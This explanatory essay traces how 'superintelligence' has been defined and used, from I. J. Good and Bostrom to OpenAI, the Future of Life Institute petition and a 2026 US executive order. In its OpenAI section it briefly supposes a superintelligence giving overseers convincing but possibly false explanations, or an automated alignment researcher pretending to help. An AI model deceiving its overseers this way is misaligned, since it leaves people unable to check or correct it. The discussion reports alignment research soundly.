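# Superintelligence: what the term means and how it differs from AGI

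## What superintelligence means and where the idea came from

Superintelligence means a possible AI system far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as one person across most of those tasks. Given a tax return, a faulty computer program and a chemistry question, an AGI would handle each about as well as a capable adult with some training in the subject. A single superintelligence would handle all three far better than the best accountant, the best programmer and the best chemist.

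*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction. It defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", short for artificial general superintelligence, as AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains that interest people. It places both on one continuum of intelligence, so they differ only in degree, though greatly.

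A system that is superhuman at only one thing is not a superintelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human, but it can only take in board positions and put out moves. Genewein and colleagues rule it out because it is a narrow superhuman system. Newer systems are harder to classify. Current AI models already beat people at many tasks without being fully general, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Judging whether a system is a superintelligence therefore requires looking at what it still does badly as well as at its superhuman results.

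### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The worry that machines might overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019) and predicted that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the subject, Muehlhauser credits the statistician I. J. Good with a mechanism by which this could happen quickly, and dates Good's first account of it to 1959.

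Good (1962) gave an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical successor. Good was assuming that going from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one costs little compared with going from no mind to an ordinary one. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later made a similar claim, that reaching human-level AI looks much harder than going from there to superintelligence, and that the last stage might take days.

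The version people usually cite is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

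This argument has two gaps. The first is that Good starts with a machine that already exceeds every human at everything, so the 1965 argument, taken alone, describes what would follow from a superintelligence but not how to get to one from an AGI. The 1962 essay partly fills this gap, because its machine sets to work once it has been educated and has learned its own design. It also seems reasonable that a machine as able as a good engineer could do some of the same work, including improving machines.

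The other gap is the word "unquestionably". That each machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or how long the work takes. Let *x* be the capability of the best machine at a given time, and suppose that it improves at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *k x*^*p*,

where *k* is a positive constant and *p* measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* = 2, the solution is *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *k x*₀ *t*), which becomes infinite at the finite time *t* = 1/(*k x*₀). This is hyperbolic growth, and it is the literal form of an explosion. If *p* is less than 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before, because improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good's premises are compatible with all three cases. Genewein and colleagues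 call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and note that in finite natural systems frictions usually slow such growth long before it runs away, which produces an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI research, which AI systems have only begun to automate.

Good recognised some of this. In a note to the 1962 essay, he acknowledged that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. He still thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling near the human level. His dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to be wary of how confidently he stated his conditional argument, though they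 do not refute it.

### Vinge's essay

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought Good's argument to a wider audience. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Good's definition and accepted the prediction of runaway growth in machine intelligence, but not the idea of a docile machine. He wrote that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" and held that existing models of the world would no longer work after it.

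Vinge's idea was broader than AI. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a single entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

He thought that the second and third might well be easier than AI, since they build on minds that already work. On the first, he linked AGI to superintelligence by arguing that if people can make a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can make a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast period, unlike Good's, has not yet ended.

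The word "singularity" in this setting goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least to a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased. Vinge cites the passage and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. The passage is therefore not evidence that von Neumann originated the idea of superintelligence or the word.

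### Bostrom's definition

Most later writing starts from a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave several versions of it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

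Both versions use the word "intellect", which places no limit on what the thing is made of. The 1998 paper mentions a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities, and Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a short piece posted online that August, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. It also doesn't matter whether the designers imitated the brain or found a quite different method.

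In 1998, Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, although they do things that no individual can. He wrote that, first, they are not intellects and, second, they are much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Better communication among the members could remove the second objection. The first depends on what counts as a single mind. Good had already noticed this problem in 1962. He imagined machines that exchange information far faster than a committee can by talking, and concluded that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

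"Greatly exceeds" rules out a system only slightly better than the best humans across the board, but it doesn't specify how much better a system must be. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, paraphrased it as "vastly exceeds", which may or may not mean a larger margin. Later authors have tried to quantify the margin.

"Cognitive performance" means that a system is judged by what it can work out, plan, invent or explain, regardless of what happens inside it. The definition does not require physical skill or consciousness. Bostrom stated in 1998 that it leaves open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences, so a person who believes that no machine will ever feel anything can still accept that one might be superintelligent. The definition also does not depend on a system's goals. A system that only answered people's questions could meet it, and so could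 one that pursued its own plans.

In 1998 the standard for comparison was the best human brains, but Bostrom's 2014 wording does not specify which humans, or how many of them working together. Two authors could both use it and mean quite different machines if one has the average person in mind and the other a Nobel laureate.

The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" distinguishes superintelligence from systems like AlphaGo, which only plays Go. It is slightly less strict than Good's definition, which required superiority in *all* intellectual activities, so that a single weakness would have disqualified a machine. How many weaknesses "virtually" permits, and whose interest counts, are matters of judgement. Bostrom meant to include a wide range of abilities, and the fields he named in 1998 include scientific creativity and general wisdom. Others can check a system's scientific discoveries,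 but there is no agreed test of general wisdom, so two people could agree on every test result for a system and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

### Three forms and four routes

The third chapter of Bostrom's book describes three ways a system could meet this definition. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans could not do in practice, however many of them there were or however fast they worked.

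Two of the three forms have a longer history. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Bostrom's 1998 posting made the same division, using the terms weak and strong superintelligence, but cautioned that the boundary might not be at all clear-cut. In the book, Bostrom argued that the three forms suit different tasks at first but that each could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind, or a large enough group, could work on designing a better mind. If he is right, the form that appears first would matter mostly in the early period.

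Genewein and colleagues list four routes by which an AGI might turn into any of these. The first is scaling, in which developers keep the general approach that produced AGI and apply more computing power to it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. The second route is a change of paradigm, in which researchers find new methods that do what more computing power alone would not. In the third, superintelligence emerges from large collectives of AI agents working together. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. This is Good's argument again, except that it starts from a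 machine at the human level instead of one already far above it. Several of these routes could run at the same time.

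## Why people say superintelligence instead of AGI

Since 2023, the word "superintelligence" has moved from a small philosophical literature into company announcements, a petition, a Senate bill and an American executive order. People prefer it to "AGI" for different reasons, and those reasons affect what they mean by it.

### To mark a higher level of capability

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), a post that chief executive Sam Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Exceeding experts requires better work, but a company might match a corporation's output through quantity alone, by running a very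 large number of copies of an AGI, none of them better than a decent employee. The post does not specify which of the two, if either, would make a system a superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that the three had not spelled out what they meant by the term.

The distinction mattered because OpenAI wanted special rules for superintelligence. It proposed an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their systems. Companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits. OpenAI argued that applying the same standards to much weaker technology would draw attention away from the dangerous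 systems. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited OpenAI, which considered the risks of existing AI systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. The post gives no figure for the threshold, so it is unclear how far above existing products it lay.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) followed in July. It announced a new team under Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, with a fifth of the computing power that the company had secured so far. The team's task was to work out within four years how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. In a footnote, OpenAI says it wrote "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level". It adds that it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose the more difficult target.

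The strength of this second reason depends on how much time passes between AGI and superintelligence. If the gap is short, a safety method that works only on human-level systems could be out of date soon after researchers finish it, so it makes sense to work on superintelligence from the start. If the gap is decades long, researchers could learn a lot from real AGIs first, and early work on superintelligence might turn out to be about the wrong kind of system.

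### Checking the work of a coworker

OpenAI also gave a technical reason why the level of capability matters. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This works only when the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and concluded that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

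Suppose that an AGI as able as a good software engineer changes part of a bank's payment program. Another engineer can read the change, ask about anything odd and catch most of the mistakes. The AGI might be careless or even dishonest, but so might a human colleague, and she has the skills to notice. Now suppose that a superintelligence gives her an entirely new payment system, built on ideas that no engineer has seen before. She may not know which tests matter, and if she asks for an explanation, a system much more capable than she is could presumably produce one that convinces her whether or not it is true.

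The line between AGI and superintelligence is not the same as the line between work that people can check and work that they can't. Ten thousand copies of an AGI could each produce work that a peer could check, but together produce far more than any group of peers had time to read. Some superhuman work is also easy to check. If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, an ordinary computer program can verify every step, however clever the idea behind it. Work is harder to check when a fault shows up only years later, or when only someone as capable as the author would see it. Advice on economic policy may have both problems. As capability rises, there will probably be more tasks whose results people can't check.

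OpenAI's plan made use of both levels. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", in effect an artificial coworker whose work people could still check, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts and align superintelligence step by step. Getting the first such researcher right had three parts:

- AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone, while the team studied how models carry over what they learned from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
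- Automated searches would look for problematic behaviour, and for problems in a model's internal workings.
- The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

Critics asked how anyone would know that the automated researcher was really helping, since a model could pretend to. They also suspected that a system able to do good alignment research would be just as good at making AI more capable, which might leave very little time to use it. The deliberately misaligned models partly address the first worry, but only if the faults that researchers put in on purpose resemble those that arise by accident. No test on a single model can resolve the second worry, which is about timing. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success. Sutskever and Leike both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team before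 the four-year plan was complete.

### Because "AGI" has become vague

People also avoid "AGI" because they no longer agree on what it means, or because they think it is almost here. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, explained OpenAI's distinction in its July 2023 newsletter by describing a generally intelligent system as one that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, as humans do. Definitions differ on how well it must perform. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median human, whereas OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A system about as good as an average person at nearly everything would meet the first definition but probably not the second, because employers mostly pay people for work at which they are better than average.

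Some of the confusion comes from carelessness. The May post separates the two terms in its opening sentence, but DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023), a news report about it published two days later, describes superintelligence as "also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI)".

Altman has argued that AGI is nearly here. In January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because people and companies define it differently. Someone who believes both things needs another word, because "AGI" no longer refers to a future event that people can prepare for.

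The term "superintelligence" solves part of this problem. A system far better than everyone at nearly everything would count as an AGI on any of these definitions, so people who disagree about whether an AGI exists could still agree that such a system went beyond AGI. They would still lack agreement about where superintelligence begins, and researchers who have tried to define levels of AI put the boundary in different places. The switch can also be seen less favorably, because a company that moves its goal from AGI to superintelligence no longer has to show that it reached the first goal. Readers who hear that AGI is more or less done can ask which definition the speaker has in mind and what a system has done to meet it.

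### As a company name or aim

Several companies have since put the word into their names and slogans. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. By using the word in roughly its older sense, the company tells investors and possible recruits that it does not intend to sell anything less advanced first.

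Meta uses the term differently. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that knows each user well and helps them with their own goals. "Personal" describes who would have the system and what they would use it for, not how capable it would be. A good assistant at about the level of an AGI, or below it, could do much of what the letter describes.

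Microsoft's phrase is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, introduced it in November 2025 to describe advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. One of his examples was a medical superintelligence that would diagnose illness at or above the level of experts. If diagnosis were all it did well, it would be a narrow superhuman system, like AlphaGo. Suleyman's phrase combines a capability with a promise about control. Bostrom's definition leaves out goals and control, which is an advantage because people can call a system superintelligent without first deciding whether it is safe.

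A company that names superintelligence as its aim may be marketing itself, but it is also telling the public something about its intentions, and its critics have taken such statements at face value. The word is very little evidence of what a product can do, though, since a company can apply it to anything. Even the Superalignment announcement, which used the word carefully, was partly meant to recruit staff.

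### To name what should not exist

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, launched a petition against building superintelligence. The early signatories included Prince Harry; Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex; Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

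The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The only definition is in a short introductory paragraph, which describes the superintelligence that AI companies aim to build as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The same paragraph praises "innovative AI tools". Because the statement targets superintelligence, people who like current AI and object only to something far beyond it can sign. A petition against AGI would have lost some of those people, and one against AI in general would have lost many more.

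This definition is close to Bostrom's, but it specifies that the comparison is with "all humans." That phrase could mean that the system outperforms each individual human, including the best specialist in every field, or that it outperforms all of humanity working together. The second standard is much harder to meet, and a system could do a great deal of damage before meeting it. Most signatories probably had the first in mind, but lawmakers would have to specify which one they meant.

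The policy writer Dean Ball objected that nobody would enjoy signing a version of the statement that explained how to carry it out. He argued that preventing superintelligence from being built anywhere would require a global body with almost unchecked power, and he didn't see how ordinary research could continue if developers had to prove safety first. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

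Both seem to be right about different things. People can make a moral demand before defining its terms, and this one was meant to show how many people share a view. But the child labour example also shows that enforcement needs a test inspectors can apply. They can check a worker's age against a birth certificate, and borderline disputes are over a year or two. An AI system has no such document, so inspectors would have to judge, before it was finished, whether it would outperform everyone at essentially everything.

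Some people who sympathised with the statement thought it should have covered AGI as well. They argued that once an AGI exists, its owners could get a superintelligence by adding hardware to make it think faster or by running more copies in parallel. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence that permits AGI would leave almost no gap between what is allowed and what is forbidden. Supporters of the narrower wording answered that there was not yet enough agreement to stop AGI, and that a statement meant to show agreement should keep to what people agree on. This answer was tactical and did not address how much capability the extra speed and copies would add.

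The term has appeared in Congress in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, explains that developers would have to submit advanced systems before deployment, or face penalties, for tests of whether someone could turn them into weapons and whether people could lose control of them. The Department of Energy would also collect data to guide future oversight, including possible regulatory frameworks for "artificial superintelligence". Regulators would thus gather evidence on existing systems before deciding what rules a superintelligence needs, whereas the petition asks for a prohibition first, with evidence required to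 lift it.

### The executive order of September 2026

In September 2026, the American government began to use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that the United States should call it "super intelligence" instead. In *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

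The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts statutes and does not require agencies to rewrite older regulations, contracts or presidential actions. The official reason is that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, reported that the president also hopes the new name will improve the reputation of AI, which many Americans dislike because they blame it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

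For now, however, the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" covers in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, without mentioning a level of capability. That law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits this description because it predicts which messages are junk and moves them out of the way. Spam filters and AlphaGo therefore both count as Super Intelligence in current federal usage.

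The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government's site on the subject, opens with the sentence "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." If it said "artificial intelligence" instead, most readers would think of chips, data centres and competition with China over commercial products. A reader who knows the word "superintelligence" from Bostrom or the petition would think the government is racing to build a machine that far surpasses every human being. Under the order's definition, only the first reading is correct. Conversely, someone who learned the word from a federal website could mistake the *Statement on Superintelligence* for a demand to ban all AI, including spam filters.

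The site applies the substitution to older policies too. It lists a July 2025 measure as "The American SI Stack", while Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) gives the original title as "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A search of federal documents for "superintelligence" will therefore show a sharp rise in late 2026 that comes from this substitution rather than from any change in the technology.

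The statutory definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language for a federal definition reflecting the capabilities described in its first section. That section describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". It doesn't compare them with people's abilities, so a definition that followed it closely would still not separate AGI from superintelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order does not commit the White House to publishing the proposal. By the end of November, no proposed text had appeared in the press. A new definition passed by Congress could change which products fall under every law that relies on the present wording.

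Until then, the order has little legal effect. As Arnold & Porter explain, it places no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. The president has gone further in his posts. On 8 October, he wrote that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November, he announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, in a post criticising a Fox News presenter for using the old one. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, said he would disregard anything said by anyone who endorsed the phrase, and that the journalist Billy Binion compared the plan to the language policing that conservatives dislike in progressives.

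It is not clear who would have to follow such a rule. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC could press listed companies to use the term by issuing guidance and questioning their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge such a requirement in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

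## Where the line between AGI and superintelligence is drawn

Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" leaves several details open, and later authors have settled them differently. A usable definition has to specify a reference group (the people the system is compared with), a breadth (the range of tasks that count and how many of them the system may fail), and a margin (how much better than those people the system has to be). It also needs rules about time and tools, since both people and the system do better with more of each.

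Suppose a system drafts better contracts than any lawyer can write in an afternoon. A firm of two hundred lawyers with a month and a good legal database might still write better ones. The system would then be superhuman compared with a single lawyer but not with the firm, and we couldn't infer from either comparison whether it can do chemistry.

### Levels and percentiles

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort AI systems into five levels of performance:

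- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better;
- Competent: at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults;
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile;
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at or above the 99th percentile;
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A narrow system can reach any of these levels. Morris and colleagues place two at the superhuman level, the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and put AlphaGo one level lower. They reserve the name ASI for a general system at the superhuman level. They think "Competent" is the closest match for most existing definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is stricter and fits "Exceptional" better.

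The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. Most people can't program, so almost any working program would put a system above the median adult, but beating the median programmer is much harder. To be rated general at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%, but they don't give a figure.

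*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scale treats breadth as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they grade breadth in five steps. A scale like theirs would make it easier to place a system that could do nearly all office work but no scientific research.

In a 2026 follow-up from DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues use a different reference group. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, giving both sides the same instructions and tools. They divide thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and calculate what share of the sample a system beats on each. The strongest profile they discuss at length is the 99th percentile on all ten.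 They also mention a stricter test, in which the system has to match the best person in the sample. One unusually gifted participant could raise that standard a lot, and the researchers note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

The top level of the 2023 scale has the same problem, because nobody can test every human. The 99th percentile is easier to estimate but much lower. Someone who reasons better than 99% of adults may not be a leading mathematician, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on every faculty and still perform worse than specialists in every field. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability.

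### Groups, gaps and people with AI

Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do this on virtually all tasks, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts may organise themselves in whatever way works best, and if one brilliant person would do better alone, the system must outperform that person.

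The experts are also limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010. Genewein and colleagues added this rule because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard keeps rising. Without it, people could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. However, the rule also gives the system an advantage that has little to do with intelligence. For example, biologists learned to edit genes with the CRISPR technique in 2012. A system that has read about CRISPR could use it immediately to plan a gene therapy, while the 2010 team would have to invent it first.

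The same report also describes an alternative test called "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. This avoids choosing a year, but it is probably stricter, since people might keep adding something useful to a very powerful system for a long time. Genewein and colleagues decided against it partly because the name could mislead. Even if people could add no intellectual work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

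The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets a higher bar for both terms than most writers do. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full" AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre points out that no human has this kind of intelligence. He defines superintelligence as a system that far surpasses people in all domains and outperforms their collective expertise, whether in quality, speed, generality or some other respect. He also names lower grades, such as "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy.

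Other authors have defined the margin by comparing it with a gap between existing minds. The philosopher David Chalmers used AI+ to mean AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes the AI+ definition in its survey. Chalmers reserved AI++ for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a smaller unit, the gap between the best humans and the median professional. It defines a superintelligence as exceeding the best humans by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks.

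At the other extreme, a definition can require almost no margin over humans. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, calls a general system superhuman if it beats a representative human player in at least one game and loses in none. Experts must also judge its play no worse than average in every game. Under this definition, a system would qualify if it won at noughts and crosses and tied with people at every other game.

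In a podcast interview in late 2025, Sam Altman suggested defining a superintelligence as a system that would do better as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large scientific laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI. This test is the opposite of the 2010 rule, because the human side gets better whenever AI does. If the person uses an older AI, the test is an ordinary comparison with a well-equipped human. But a person using the system under test could tie with it by handing over every decision, so the system would win only if people tended to make its work worse by interfering.

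The table sets out these definitions on the four points.

| Definition | Reference group | Breadth | Margin | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks | At or above the median | Left open |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Every human | Most non-physical tasks | Any | Left open |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal | Today's individuals |
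| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | A reliable win | Experts get ten years and 2010 technology; the system takes about a tenth of the time |
| Genewein and colleagues, alternative ASI | The system working with a large group of people | General intelligence | People add virtually nothing | People have the system itself |
| Keep the Future Human, full AGI | Top human experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Equal or better | The system works without human help |
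| Keep the Future Human, superintelligence | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far" | Greater speed can count towards the margin |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between them | Not specified |
| Sam Altman | Any person | A few very demanding jobs | Better | The person may use AI |

Definitions differ on how to classify a system slightly better than the best human specialist in every field. Aguirre would call it a full AGI. Morris and colleagues would call it ASI, because it outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level in every field, but not above it, would be a form of superintelligence between their two terms, and this system is only slightly better than that. Under the AI Futures rule, it falls well short of superintelligence. A forecaster who expects AGI in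 2035 and another who expects superintelligence that year might therefore be predicting the same kind of system.

Some definitions also leave the rules on tools unsettled. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have AI tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. Their example is the self-driving car, whose realistic alternative is a driver with modern safety aids. Beating a driver without those aids wouldn't show that the car is safe enough. Comparing a system with its realistic alternative seems right for deciding whether to use it. It is less suitable for marking a fixed point in history, because the answer would change with each new driving aid.

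### A single score for every task

Instead of choosing a reference group, one could try to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, and both are also among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*. They score an agent *π*, meaning any rule for choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far, as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

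where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer program could simulate. An environment includes both a world and a rule for handing out rewards in it, so each one is in effect a task. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

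The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a task that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. There are infinitely many environments but only finitely many short programs, so weights that add up to a finite total must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. Legg and Hutter also had a philosophical reason for this weighting, Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more initial belief.

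An idealised agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier, achieves the highest possible score. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers all the computable ones, gives each an initial probability according to the same simplicity weighting, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. At each step it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward over the whole mixture. Υ is the expected reward over that same mixture, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. Other agents can still do better at particular tasks, as a chess program can at chess, because it has the rules built in while AIXI has to discover them.

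Nobody can compute either the score or AIXI. To find the shortest program for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. AIXI needs the same information for its initial probabilities. Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for linear gains in intelligence. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, over a lifetime of learning. A fair comparison with a finished model would require an AIXI that had already seen the same training data.

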